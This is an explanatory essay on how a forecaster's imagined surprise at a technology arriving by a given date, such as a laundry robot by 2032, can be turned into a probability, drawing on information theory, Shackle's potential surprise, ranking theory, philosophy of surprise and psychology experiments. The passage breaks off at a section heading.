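# Turning mild surprise at a technology timeline into a probability

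## What a forecaster means by "I would be mildly surprised"

Technology forecasters estimate when a technology will exist or reach a stated level of performance. They publish their estimates as dates, ranges of dates or probabilities, but some start by imagining that the technology has or has not arrived by a certain year and noticing how surprised they would be. They must then turn that reaction into a number to bet on the forecast, score it or compare it with someone else's.

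A forecaster who says at the end of 2026, "I would be mildly surprised if this technology arrived by the end of 2032," might mean that the probability is 35%, 20% or 10%. She might mean 35% if she is always a little surprised when the less likely of two outcomes happens. She might mean 20% if she calls nothing surprising until the odds against it are three or four to one. She might mean 10% if she keeps "very surprised" for one chance in a hundred and "astonished" for one in a thousand, which makes "mildly surprised" the obvious choice for one in ten.

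Readers then make their own guess at the probability. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote that it was "a live possibility" that an error-correcting quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm, a code-breaking procedure, before the next US presidential election. MEXC's *Bitcoin Quantum Threat*, an article on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, describes him in its headline as an expert who "predicts" the breakthrough by then. That wording suggests a probability above 50%, though Aaronson's phrase could mean 5%.

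### From a picture to a number

Suppose the technology is a robot that does a household's laundry. The forecaster goes through five steps:

1. She fixes the date, 31 December 2032.
2. She pictures the milestone reached (a shop selling the robot, a neighbour who owns one) or not reached.
3. She notices her reaction before she starts to argue with it.
4. She names its strength: a shrug, mild surprise, shock.
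5. She assigns a number, say 20%.

For the second step, Nanda recommends in *When You Already Know the Answer* making the scene as concrete as possible, adding what one would see and hear, and taking some quiet time over it. Nanda calls these tips speculative, and nearly all the accompanying examples concern everyday matters, such as fixing a bug in a program or putting off a chore.

The first four steps closely follow a technique from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Sabien (2021), in the workshops' *Participant Handbook*, starts from the "inner simulator", the intuitive expectations that people build up from experience and use when they catch a falling pen or see from a friend's face that something is wrong. To consult those expectations with the "surprise-o-meter", people visualise a scenario from start to finish and check whether they believe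 that things would go that way. Sabien lists "seems right/shrug", "surprised" and "shocked" as common results. A later version of the chapter, *Murphyjitsu*, adds a rating from one to ten, so that people learn to feel the difference between a three and a five, but it has no rule for turning these ratings into percentages.

CFAR had little need of such a rule, because it taught the technique for checking plans. Sabien cites an experiment in which 37 psychology students estimated how long their theses would take if everything went as badly as possible. Their average estimate was 48.6 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5. To correct for this optimism, a planner imagines that months have passed and the plan has failed. If the failure would be a shock, the planner can go ahead. Otherwise, the planner looks for the most likely cause of failure, changes the plan to prevent it, and imagines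 failure again. Raemon, in *Inner Simulator / Surprise-o-meter*, recommends the technique for pre-mortems, exercises in which people assume that a project has failed and ask why. CFAR's *Surprise as a Cue to Probability* gives the example of someone who feels sure of finishing a project by Thursday, pictures Thursday night with the work undone, and realises that this would not be very surprising. It also reports an experiment that found no gain in accuracy from the technique.

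In all these uses, the planner only has to tell whether she is shocked, or notice that a rating has dropped from seven to six. The forecaster's fifth step requires more, because she must know what probability a given strength of reaction corresponds to. A person can rank her own surprises well and still not know whether her "mild" means 10% or 35%.

The teachers also limit when the reaction should be trusted. *Murphyjitsu* recommends consulting the inner simulator only in areas where it has "representative data", because it will often give a confident answer even when it doesn't. For example, a driver who skids on ice for the first time slams on the brakes because braking has always stopped the car before, but on ice that is the wrong response. Sabien adds that intuition handles large numbers badly, as when people offer about the same amount to save 8,000 birds from an oil spill as to save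 800,000.

Both warnings apply to the laundry robot. The forecaster has met or missed hundreds of deadlines like Thursday's, but she has seen only a handful of major household machines arrive, and perhaps none like this one. If her intuition is as insensitive to the number of years as it is to the number of birds, arrival by 2032 and arrival by 2040 may feel much the same to her, although arrival by 2040 must be at least as probable and is probably much more so.

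### The forecaster's vocabulary

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a statement being true. For example, a ticket might pay $100 if the robot is on sale by the end of 2032. If the forecaster thinks $20 is a fair price for that ticket, her credence that the robot will be on sale by then is 20%.

An arrival distribution is a forecaster's set of probabilities for every possible arrival date, including never, rather than a credence about a single date. She might put 20% on arrival by the end of 2032, another 40% on the years from 2033 to 2050, 30% on later years and 10% on never. Few people can write down a whole distribution, so surveys ask for a few points on it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes a large survey of AI researchers in which each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. Analysts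 then fitted a continuous curve to the three points, which also involves judgement.

The annual hazard is the probability that the milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Suppose the forecaster thinks this hazard is the same every year, and call it *h*. The chance that six years pass without an arrival is (1 − *h*)⁶. If her credence in arrival by the end of 2032 is *p*, then 1 − *p* = (1 − *h*)⁶, so *h* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/6). The table shows *h* for each of the three readings of her sentence, and when arrival becomes more likely than not if the hazard stays the same.

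| What "mildly surprised" means | Fair odds against arrival by the end of 2032 | Annual hazard, if constant | Year in which the chance of arrival passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 1.7% | 2066 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 3.7% | 2045 |
| 35% | 13 to 7 | 6.9% | 2036 |

Different readings of "mildly" can shift the year when the probability of arrival reaches 50% by three decades. This estimate assumes a constant hazard, which is crude and rules out the technology never arriving.

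Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. For the robot they might read: "A company sells, to any household in at least one country, a machine that washes, dries and folds clothes without help, for under $10,000, by 31 December 2032." Without the folding requirement, a combined washer-dryer might count. Good criteria are hard to write, even for people who have thought about the subject. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers thirty questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He admits in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update* (Carlini, 2025) that one of them would be hard to evaluate accurately.

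Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the things she gives a 20% chance will happen. Checking this normally means waiting for the outcomes, but Carlini could show in advance that his readers were poorly calibrated on one question. He had asked them for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the true answer, so about nine in ten ranges should have contained it. When the question was how the best AI system would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer could fall inside more than half of them.

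### By a date, not by a date, in a year

"Surprised if it arrived by the end of 2032" concerns the whole period up to that date. Many forecasters instead say they would be surprised if a technology did not arrive. Aaronson, in *And yet quantum computing continues to progress*, wrote that "it would be a surprise if we couldn't" have hundreds of error-corrected qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, within a decade, provided people really wanted them. If surprise means 20% to him, his probability of arrival is 80%, but a reader who misses the "couldn't" will put it at 20%. Knowing that a forecaster would be surprised by arrival also doesn't tell us whether she would be surprised by non-arrival. The laundry forecaster may find it unsurprising if there is no robot by the end of 2032, or she may find that slightly surprising too. In the second case, she can't give both outcomes a low probability,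 because the two probabilities have to add up to 100%.

Arrival in one particular year is much less likely than arrival by 2032. If the forecaster spreads her 20% evenly over the six years from 2027 to 2032, each year gets about 3%. But the thought of a robot going on sale in 2030 may surprise her no more than the thought of one going on sale at some point by 2032, because she pictures nearly the same thing in both cases.

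A published forecast shows how far these quantities can differ. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) discusses when Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting powerful AI soon, thinks an AI system will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that the system will exist by then. His median, the year by which arrival is as likely as not, is 2030, and his middle 80% runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. So he could be surprised by an arrival in 2028 without contradicting his forecast, even though that is his most likely year.

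Picturing a particular year can also mislead, because someone who imagines the milestone arriving in 2031 may silently assume that it had not arrived by 2030. Her surprise then reflects the hazard, which is the probability of arrival in 2031 given no earlier arrival. Ord splits Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. If the current term ends without an arrival, 72% of the probability remains, so the next term's chance rises to 35/72, or 49%, which is roughly 15% a year over four years. The same calculation for the term after that gives 13/37, or 35%, which is about 10% a year. The right probability for the next term is therefore either 35% or 49%, depending on whether the forecaster pictures herself looking ahead from today or from the start of that term.

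### Milestones that are hard to test

A forecaster has little chance to find out whether her reactions to a milestone were any good when people dispute whether it has arrived, learn of it only slowly, or have no simple way to check it.

A disputed definition causes problems even before the forecast date arrives, because people may differ in how surprised they would be simply because they are imagining different events. One person might picture a laboratory prototype folding a towel, while another pictures a robot in every kitchen. Ord compares artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board, to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers at the bottom can see the cloud clearly and plan for it sensibly, but once they are in thickening mist, they cannot agree on whether they have entered it. He notes that an article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing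 AI already qualified, though he would set the bar somewhat higher.

A commenter on the essay argued for precise resolution criteria, because nobody knows how to check when AI "could take over from humanity" and people would probably argue for years over whether it had reached that point. Ord conceded the vagueness but defended his choice. A checkable substitute, such as AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs, makes the forecast depend on the last 1% of those jobs, some of which may stay with humans for legal or personal reasons. The forecaster then needs a second forecast to link the substitute to the change that matters for planning. Both have a point, and the choice depends on the purpose. The checkable version is better for learning what probability one's own "mild" stands for, because it at least produces an answer.

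A forecast with a deadline can still be hard to judge after the deadline passes. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts for that year, says that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was "probably" wrong about one of his. The same sentence expresses the remaining doubt in terms of surprise: "I wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was/is pretty high."

Technology forecasts also take longer to check. Someone who says she would be mildly surprised if her train came late can learn within a few months how often that happens, but the laundry forecaster must wait until 2033. *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, an essay on training one's judgement, criticizes the available feedback as either quick but aimed at the wrong skill, or very slow and noisy. Forecasts of distant technology get the slow, noisy kind.

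The number of comparable outcomes matters as much as the delay. Say a forecaster would be mildly surprised if any of ten unrelated technologies arrived in time, and two of them do. If "mildly surprised" meant a 10% probability, the chance of exactly two arrivals is 19%. If it meant 35%, the chance is 18%. Even after years of record-keeping, she could not tell which probability she had meant. Fifty outcomes would be enough, since she would expect about five arrivals at 10% and seventeen or eighteen at 35%. But few people follow fifty technologies closely enough to react to each, and technologies that depend on the same chips, batteries or funding tend to arrive early or late together, so fifty forecasts may carry no more information than a dozen independent ones.

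## Theory: is surprise a measure of probability?

If a forecaster can't learn from her track record what probability her "mild surprise" stands for, she could try a theory of surprise. Some theories give a formula for converting probability into surprise, which she could run backwards. On others, surprise is not a form of probability, and on several of these "I would be mildly surprised if the robot arrived by the end of 2032" doesn't correspond to any percentage.

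### Counting heads

The best-known formula linking surprise to probability comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication. It defines the surprisal of an outcome with probability *p* as −log₂ *p* bits. A 50% outcome has one bit of surprisal, a 25% outcome has two, a 12.5% outcome has three, and a certain outcome has none. The three readings of the forecaster's sentence give arrival by the end of 2032 a probability of 35%, 20% or 10%, which corresponds to 1.5, 2.3 or 3.3 bits.

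*Information is surprise*, an article in the mathematics magazine Plus, explains why surprise is measured with a logarithm, even though 1/*p* also grows as an outcome becomes less probable. The surprise of two unrelated pieces of news should be the sum of the two surprises, but the probabilities of unrelated outcomes multiply, and so do their reciprocals. Logarithms turn that product into a sum. If the robot has a 20% chance and some unrelated event has a 25% chance, the chance of both is 5%. The surprise of both happening is 4.3 bits, the sum of 2.3 bits for the robot and 2 bits for the other event.

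Surprisal can also be expressed in coin tosses: an outcome with *s* bits is as improbable as *s* heads in a row from a fair coin. A 20% chance falls between two heads and three. Each additional head is more surprising, but the formula doesn't define how many count as "mild". Rovetta (2025), in *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference*, argues that no universal scale exists on which a given number of bits is high or low. He asks how many heads in a row would make him suspect a biased coin. He might settle for four or five if he were merely curious, but wait for seven or eight if a false accusation would have serious consequences. The same person's threshold for the same coin could therefore move from roughly 5% to roughly 0.5%.

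The spacing between levels of surprise also depends on the formula chosen. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 formulas, proposed mostly for studying the brain. One is simply 1 − *p*. It ranks outcomes in the same order as surprisal, so an experiment that measures only the ranking can't distinguish the two. But when a probability falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, 1 − *p* barely rises, while surprisal rises by one bit, as much as when a probability falls from 20% to 10%. A forecaster who rates her surprise at three out of ten therefore can't convert that rating to a probability until she knows which formula her ratings follow.

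The blogger hamishtodd1 suggests in *BOO to Probability and percentages, YAY to Surprise!* that people state surprise scores in bits instead of percentages, and points out that scoring forecasters by the surprisal of what happens rewards honesty, because they get the lowest expected score by giving the probabilities they actually believe. The drawback is that nobody can check a set of scores by adding them up. If arrival has 2.3 bits, non-arrival must have 0.3. Giving each 2 bits would account for only 50% of the probability.

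### When the outcome changes the forecaster's mind

Modirshanechi and colleagues describe someone who opens the curtains and sees a snowy street after a forecast of sun. She may be surprised because she expected something else, or because she must now trust the forecast less. Surprisal measures how improbable the snow was, while Bayesian surprise measures how much her beliefs change after seeing it.

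Let π(θ) be her probability for each hypothesis θ before the outcome and π′(θ) her probability afterwards. Bayesian surprise is the sum over all hypotheses of π(θ) log₂ [π(θ)/π′(θ)]. This sum is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is zero when the outcome doesn't change her beliefs.

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both give the laundry robot a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2032. Ana thinks the outcome depends on luck, such as whether an investor likes the project, so the robot's arrival would teach her nothing about robotics. Ben thinks household robotics is equally likely to be nearly solved or far from solved. He gives the robot a 36% chance of arriving in the first case and a 4% chance in the second, which average to 20%.

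If the robot arrives, the surprisal is 2.3 bits for both Ana and Ben. Ana's Bayesian surprise is zero. Ben's credence in "nearly solved" rises from 50% to 90%, so his Bayesian surprise is 0.74 bits. If the robot doesn't arrive, his credence falls to 40% and his Bayesian surprise is only 0.03 bits.

So a person's Bayesian surprise doesn't reveal her probability. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that, in general, Bayesian surprise can't be calculated from surprisal alone because it depends on the whole distribution of beliefs. If imagined surprise works even partly like this, Ben will report more of it than Ana even though both put the probability at 20%, and a listener will wrongly conclude that he thinks the robot is less likely. The problem is probably worse for new technologies than for late trains, because a late train rarely changes anyone's view of railways much.

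One of the other formulas in the taxonomy makes an outcome more surprising the more confident the person was in her beliefs. Another compares the outcome's probability if the environment had just changed abruptly with its probability if it had not. Modirshanechi and colleagues find no consensus on which definition is right.

### Dividing up the future

Surprisal can't be the same thing as surprise. Suppose the forecaster is sure that the robot will arrive within the next 25 years and gives each year a 4% chance. Whichever year it arrives, the surprisal will be 4.6 bits, more than that of four heads in a row. If surprisal were surprise, she could be certain today that the arrival year will surprise her more than four heads in a row would, even though she already knows that one of these equally likely years will come up.

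The mathematician Warren Weaver proposed a remedy in 1948. His index divides the probability one would expect the outcome to have, on average, by the probability of the outcome that occurred. Hsia (2013), in *Belief and Surprise*, writes it as (Σ *p*ⱼ²)/*p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of what happened and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Each probability is squared because it is also its own weight in the average.

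For the 25 equal years, the sum is 25 × 0.04² = 0.04. Dividing by each year's probability, 0.04, gives an index of 1, so no year is surprising. If there are instead only two outcomes, arrival within the first five years (20%) and arrival later (80%), the sum is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. The index is then 0.68/0.2 = 3.4 for early arrival and 0.68/0.8 = 0.85 for later arrival.

The index gives equally sensible results for ordinary counts. Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, goes through R. M. Redheffer's 1951 calculation that when a count follows the Poisson distribution with a large average λ, the average probability is about 1/(2√(πλ)). For a shop that averages 100 customers a day, arriving independently, the average probability is about 2.8% and the chance of exactly 100 customers is about 4%, so the index is 0.7. Although exactly 100 customers come only about one day in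 25, no other number would be less surprising.

But Weaver's index depends on how the forecaster lists the outcomes. The table shows one event, arrival within the first five years, under three ways of dividing the same 25 years.

| How the forecaster divides the 25 years | Average probability expected | Index for arrival in the first five years |
|---|---|---|
| First five years, then everything later | 0.68 | 3.4 |
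| Five periods of five years | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| First five years together, then each later year separately | 0.072 | 0.36 |

The event's probability is 20% in every row, and its surprisal is 2.3 bits. A forecaster is unlikely to say whether she was thinking in terms of "soon" and "later" or going through a calendar date by date, but early arrival should surprise her only in the first case.

According to *Another Non-Anthropic Paradox*, an essay about rare events, the division depends on which outcomes people are watching for. They watch for long runs of heads by default, but for a particular jumble of heads and tails only if they committed to it beforehand. The same applies to years. If the forecaster has told everyone that the robot will come in 2041, her outcomes are "2041" and "some other year", and a correct guess has an index of 23, while for a colleague who never singled out 2041 the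 index is 1.

Dessalles (2011), in *A Structural Model of Intuitive Probability*, tries to measure probability without a list of outcomes, using how much simpler a thing is to describe than expected. A five-digit number on a car's mileage counter normally takes five digits to specify, but 33333 takes one digit and an instruction to repeat it. That saves four digits, or 13.3 bits, which Dessalles converts into a subjective probability of one in 10,000. In a small pilot experiment, he offered 26 people in a café a choice of lottery combinations, all equally likely to win. Nobody picked 1-2-3-4-5-6, and several said it could not come up.

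This theory may describe surprise well, but if it does, surprise is a worse guide to probability. A robot going on sale on 1 January 2050 would seem a stranger coincidence than one going on sale on 9 March 2047, even though a sensible forecaster would give the two dates about the same probability.

### Potential surprise

The economist G. L. S. Shackle rejected probability altogether. According to Levi's summary in *Potential surprise* (2010), Shackle introduced his measure of surprise in *Expectation in Economics* (1949) to explain the expectations behind decisions, especially those of investors. He thought that people can never list everything that might happen. This makes probabilities awkward to use, because they must add up to 100%, so anyone who thinks of a new possibility has to take its probability from the old ones.

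Potential surprise measures how hard it is to believe that an outcome is possible. Spohn (2017), in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, puts Shackle's rules into modern form. The scale runs from 0 (no surprise) to 1 (the surprise of an impossibility). The surprise of "A or B" is the smaller of the surprises of A and B. Since "A or not A" is bound to happen, its surprise is 0, so at least one of A and "not A" must have zero surprise.

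Computer scientists later developed the same structure in a different way and called it possibility theory. An outcome's possibility is 1 minus its surprise. *Belief Revision and Incongruity* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Prade, 2023), a paper on the logic of jokes, calls Shackle's theory the first version of possibility theory.

Suppose the forecaster's mild surprise at arrival by the end of 2032 is a potential surprise of 0.3. The table compares what this implies with what a probability of 20% would imply.

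| | If she means a probability of 20% | If she means a potential surprise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No robot by the end of 2032 | Probability 80% | Surprise 0 |
| Arrival in the likeliest single year from 2027 to 2032 | Probability between 3.3% and 20% | Surprise 0.3 |
| Arrival by the end of 2040 | Probability at least 20% | Surprise at most 0.3 |
| Fair price of a ticket that pays $100 on arrival by the end of 2032 | $20 | Not determined |

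She leans towards non-arrival, but by an unknown amount.

The second row applies to a forecaster who is no more surprised by arrival in 2030 than by arrival at any time up to 2032. If both reactions mean 20%, she has left no probability for the other five years. Under Shackle's rule she has made no mistake, because a period is exactly as surprising as its least surprising year. If she judges the whole period by the one scene she finds easiest to believe, the "smaller of the two" rule may describe her imagined surprise better than addition does.

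Shackle's rules can also represent ignorance. Hsia asks whether a restaurant run by the Chang family in Ottawa, Kansas, will hire a new waiter next month. He knows nothing about the place, so neither outcome would surprise him, and both can have zero potential surprise. They can't both have zero surprisal, because two opposite outcomes with equal surprisal must have one bit each.

However, Shackle's rules forbid being surprised by both an outcome and its opposite, and people sometimes are. Hsia's example is Richard Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker, but presumably not one because he was a Republican. It would be somewhat surprising to learn either that he was a pacifist or that he wasn't. A robotics forecaster who is impressed by the latest demonstrations but remembers forty years of broken promises could be in the same position. Shackle's rules would require her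 to withdraw one of the two reactions. Hsia prefers a looser system, belief functions, in which surprise at an outcome equals one's belief in its opposite. In this system, a person's beliefs in an outcome and in its opposite can both be above zero, as long as they total no more than 1.

Spohn, who is sympathetic to this family of theories, thinks Shackle's version needs more argument. Shackle defends the rule about opposites at length but hardly defends the stronger rule about "A or B". His only method for measuring potential surprise relies on just-noticeable differences in feeling, so in practice the values only rank outcomes. A value of 0.3 means only that the outcome is more surprising than one at 0.2.

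Believers in probability have an older objection, from the philosopher Frank Ramsey's argument about betting. Suppose that each year from 2027 to 2032 surprises the forecaster equally. By Shackle's rule, the whole period surprises her as much as any one year. If she sets equal prices for equal surprise, she might buy or sell any ticket that pays $100 for $10. A bettor buys the six-year ticket from her for $10 and sells her the six one-year tickets for $60. If the robot arrives during those six years, she pays out $100 on the six-year ticket and collects $100 on one of the others. If it doesn't, no ticket pays. She loses $50 either way.

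Hsia replies that everyday decisions aren't bets against a cunning opponent, so nobody is obliged to have beliefs that such an opponent couldn't exploit. That is a fair defence of potential surprise as an account of belief, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has to name prices or percentages.

In *The surprise account of modal knowledge acquisition*, Boardman (2026) revives Shackle's idea in a less demanding form, proposing that people learn what is possible through "surprise tests". A person imagines that something is the case, and if the thought surprises her, she judges it impossible; otherwise she judges it possible. This is how she knows at once that an infant couldn't climb to the top of the Eiffel Tower. She learns only whether the imagined event is compatible with what she already accepts, so a laundry robot by 2032 might pass the test whether its probability is 5% or 60%.

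### Ranks and orders of magnitude

Spohn's own theory, ranking theory, keeps the "smaller of the two" rule but makes more use of the numbers. It assigns every statement a rank of 0, 1, 2 and so on, which expresses how firmly a person disbelieves it. Rank 0 means that she doesn't disbelieve it at all. *Ranking Theory* (Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, 2021) explains that to believe a statement is to disbelieve its opposite. So if she believes that no robot will arrive by 2032, arrival has a rank above 0 and non-arrival has rank 0.

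Spohn regards the treatment of new evidence as a main advantage of his theory over Shackle's. The rank of a statement given some evidence is the rank of the two together minus the rank of the evidence. Say the forecaster gives rank 2 to "a big manufacturer announces a robot and it arrives by 2032" and rank 3 to "a big manufacturer announces a robot and it does not arrive by 2032". The announcement then has rank 2, the smaller of the two. Once it is made, arrival drops to rank 0 and non-arrival to rank 1, so she now believes that the robot will arrive by 2032.

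Ranks behave roughly like orders of magnitude of probability. Suppose rank 1 means about 1%, rank 2 means about one in 10,000, and each further rank divides the probability by 100. The probability that either a rank 1 outcome or a rank 2 outcome happens is then about 1.01%, which is still rank 1, as the "smaller of the two" rule says it should be. The probability that two independent outcomes both happen is the product of their probabilities, so their ranks add.

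The approximation works when there are a few outcomes with very different probabilities, but it breaks down when many outcomes have similar probabilities, as with twenty-five equally probable years. The technology must arrive in one of those years, so at least one year has rank 0, and since the forecaster treats them all alike, every year does. This matches Weaver's view that no year is surprising. However, "within the first five years" also has rank 0, and so would "within the first year" if she spread her expectations evenly over a thousand years. Under these rules, a forecaster can be even mildly surprised by an early arrival only if she disbelieves each early year individually.

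Ranks are also too coarse for this question. Probabilities of 35%, 20% and 10% differ by less than a factor of four, so all three readings of "mildly surprised" would probably get the same rank. Spohn also admits, in a footnote to a survey of the theory, that he chose the ranks in an example arbitrarily, though plausibly, just as he would have to choose subjective probabilities.

Philosophers disagree about a related problem. At the start of Tom Stoppard's play *Rosencrantz and Guildenstern Are Dead*, a coin lands heads 92 times in a row. *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising* (Smith, 2017) relies on a conjunction principle: if two independent events are each unsurprising, it is unsurprising for both to happen. Each head is unsurprising, so Smith adds one toss at a time and concludes that 92 heads in a row is unsurprising too. The principle follows from Shackle's theory and from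 Spohn's.

The principle leads to bad forecasts about technology. Suppose the robot needs five independent advances (cheap hands, better vision, longer-lasting batteries and so on) and the forecaster gives each a 70% chance of coming in time. None would surprise her. Smith's principle implies that the finished robot shouldn't surprise her either, yet the chance of all five is only 17%. With ten such advances it would be below 3%. A forecaster who checks her surprise one step at a time and never multiplies the probabilities will expect complicated technologies far too soon.

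### What improbability leaves out

Smith has a point against surprisal. A run of 92 heads has 92 bits of surprisal, but so does every other exact sequence of 92 tosses, and most of those sequences surprise nobody. *Probability and Surprising Events* (Ballivian, 2014) similarly notes that 100 tails in a row would be astonishing, though just as probable as any particular jumbled sequence of 50 heads and 50 tails. Philosophers have long agreed that an event must be more than improbable to be surprising, but have disagreed about what else is required.

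Paul Horwich argues, and Ballivian agrees, that a surprising event casts doubt on what we believed about the circumstances. *How surprising is it to throw 92 heads in a row? (2017)*, a blog post replying to Smith, similarly attributes the surprise to our prior information that the coins are ordinary. If we gave a double-headed coin one chance in a million at the start, a single tail would rule it out, but 92 heads would raise the odds that the coin is double-headed to about 5 × 10²¹ to 1.

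George Schlesinger counts an event as surprising only if both the exact event and the kind of event it belongs to are improbable. Lange (2008), answering a question on a philosophy website, uses a similar distinction to compare sequences of twenty coin tosses. Twenty heads is as likely as any other exact sequence, but only one sequence is all heads, while 184,756 have ten heads and ten tails. David Harker requires the event to go against our expectations, so an event we had no expectations about doesn't qualify.

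All three accounts can explain why arrival in 2041 would not surprise a forecaster who gave every year 4%. That year casts no doubt on her beliefs, is of the same kind as the other years, and contradicts no expectation. The accounts differ on arrival within the first five years, which has a probability of 20%. On Horwich's account, it surprises Ben, who would have to revise his view of robotics, but not Ana, who would attribute it to luck. On Schlesinger's account, the answer depends on whether "early arrival" is a genuine kind, which again raises the problem of how to divide up the calendar. On Harker's account, the forecaster must have expected a later arrival, and it is unclear whether giving later arrival 80%, or 65%, is enough to count as expecting it.

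Baras and Na'aman, in *What Makes Something Surprising?*, think that all these answers make the same mistake of looking only at evidence and belief. They ask when surprise is fitting, meaning when an event deserves it. Psychologists such as Maguire, Maguire and Keane, in *Making Sense of Surprise*, have run experiments on the separate question of what people actually feel. Baras and Na'aman hold that an event deserves surprise to the extent that it is both justifiably unexpected and significant to the person.

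They argue from variations on a lottery win. It isn't surprising that someone won. Nor is it surprising, to a stranger, that John and Lisa Robinson of Tennessee won, although the odds against them were 292 million to one. But the win becomes surprising if:

- the Robinsons are our friends;
- they had promised to spend the money on a vaccine search, and it succeeds;
- Nostradamus predicted their win centuries ago;
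- they won $533 million on their 53rd anniversary with the 533rd ticket they had ever bought, which they filled out at 5:33 p.m.

Only the Nostradamus case gives us a reason to revise our general beliefs about the world. The others matter to us personally, morally or, in the case of the repeated digits, aesthetically.

This account makes it harder to convert surprise into a percentage. If people's reactions follow it even roughly, a forecaster will be more surprised by a household robot than by a new kind of washing powder when both have a 20% chance, and the owner of a chain of launderettes will be more surprised by the robot than the forecaster is. Inferring probabilities from their reactions would therefore make important technologies look less likely than they are. Baras and Na'aman even think that someone who has bought half the tickets in a high-stakes lottery could fittingly be somewhat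 surprised by either result. If so, a forecaster could be mildly surprised by a world-changing technology to which she had given a 50% chance.

They also offer no way to correct for significance. They find it hard to say whether winning €1,000,000 in a thousand-ticket lottery is more or less surprising than winning €1,000 in a million-ticket one, because nothing determines how to weigh improbability against significance.

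A probabilist can answer the Robinson case with Weaver's index. A stranger to the couple lists only one outcome, "someone I don't know wins", which was nearly certain. Their friends list "people I know win" separately, and its probability was tiny. Baras and Na'aman object that the Jacobsons, another couple of strangers, were just as unlikely to win, so low probability can't be what sets the friends apart. The odds were equal, but the probabilist's point is that the stranger never listed the Jacobsons separately. On this reply, though, the outcomes people distinguish depend on what they care about, so significance still affects surprise through the list of outcomes. The reply also can't explain why winning $1,000,000 should be more surprising than winning $1 at the same odds. A probabilist has to say that the bigger prize brings more joy but no more surprise, which Baras and Na'aman find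 implausible for an emotion that people actually feel.

On their account, when two cases differ only in how expectable they are, the less expectable one is still more surprising. The same robot matters to the forecaster about equally whether it arrives by 2032 or by 2034, so the difference in the forecaster's surprise at the two dates should mostly reflect probability, even if neither reaction can be converted into a probability on its own.

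The probabilist can also point out that "surprised" often doesn't describe an emotion. In Baras and Na'aman's example, a colleague says she was surprised to find no traffic on the way to work, and she means only that she had expected traffic. If a forecaster uses the word in this way, significance no longer matters, and "mildly surprised" is a vague way of stating a credence. But then it no longer describes the gut reaction she set out to consult. She already had a rough probability, and she learned nothing new by picturing the robot in the shop.

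## Experiments on what makes people feel surprised

In some experiments on surprise, people see a quiz answer or a lottery result and rate how surprised they are. In others, they read about a situation and rate how surprised they would be if it ended in a certain way. A forecaster who pictures a laundry robot in a shop is also judging an imagined outcome, and findings about real outcomes don't always apply to imagined ones.

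### Surprise falls as probability rises

In *Exploring the Strength of Association between the Components of Emotion Syndromes*, Reisenzein (2000) gave people a computerised quiz. They chose an answer to each question, said how certain they were, and rated their surprise after seeing the correct answer. Reisenzein used their certainty to calculate how unexpected each correct answer was. *The Cognitive-Evolutionary Model of Surprise* (Reisenzein, Horstmann and Schützwohl, 2017), a review of the research, reports that the correlation between unexpectedness and surprise within each person's ratings averaged 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. So people rank their own surprises fairly well, though not necessarily on a shared scale. Facial expressions were a much weaker sign of surprise, since only about 30% of people raised their eyebrows or showed any other part of a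 surprised expression even when an answer was highly surprising.

An experimenter can set the odds in a lottery but can't control how certain people are in a quiz. Reisenzein and colleagues cite three lottery studies in which surprise at wins and losses rose as the experimenters made those outcomes less likely. In *Surprise*, Mellers, Fincher and colleagues (2013) describe a similar result for imagined gambles with stakes of $10 or $100 and a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of winning. People thought a win would be more surprising than a loss when the chance of winning was 10%, and a loss more surprising than a win when it was 90%. In some older gambling experiments, the same research group measured pleasure and assumed that surprise was 1 minus the probability, so those experiments don't add support.

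Children take years to learn the connection between low probability and surprise. *Calculated Feelings* (Doan, Friedman and Denison, 2023) describes an experiment in which children judged which of two girls would be more surprised. Each girl got a red gumball from a machine, but one girl's machine held a smaller share of red gumballs. Seven-year-olds chose the girl with the lower chance, five-year-olds guessed, and four-year-olds chose the girl with the higher chance. Six-year-olds chose correctly if the experimenter had first made them think about the chances. Adults may therefore rate how surprising an imagined outcome would be by applying a rule they learned as children, that unlikely things are surprising, without consulting any feeling. If so, they would learn nothing new about the outcome's probability from the rating.

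According to Reisenzein and colleagues, the formula 1 − *p* fits surprise ratings very well for quiz answers and for lotteries with two outcomes. But it doesn't match how people talk. If surprise runs from 0 to 1 and "mild" means 0.3, the formula gives the outcome a 70% chance, and hardly anyone would say they'd be mildly surprised by something they expected to happen.

### The expected alternative

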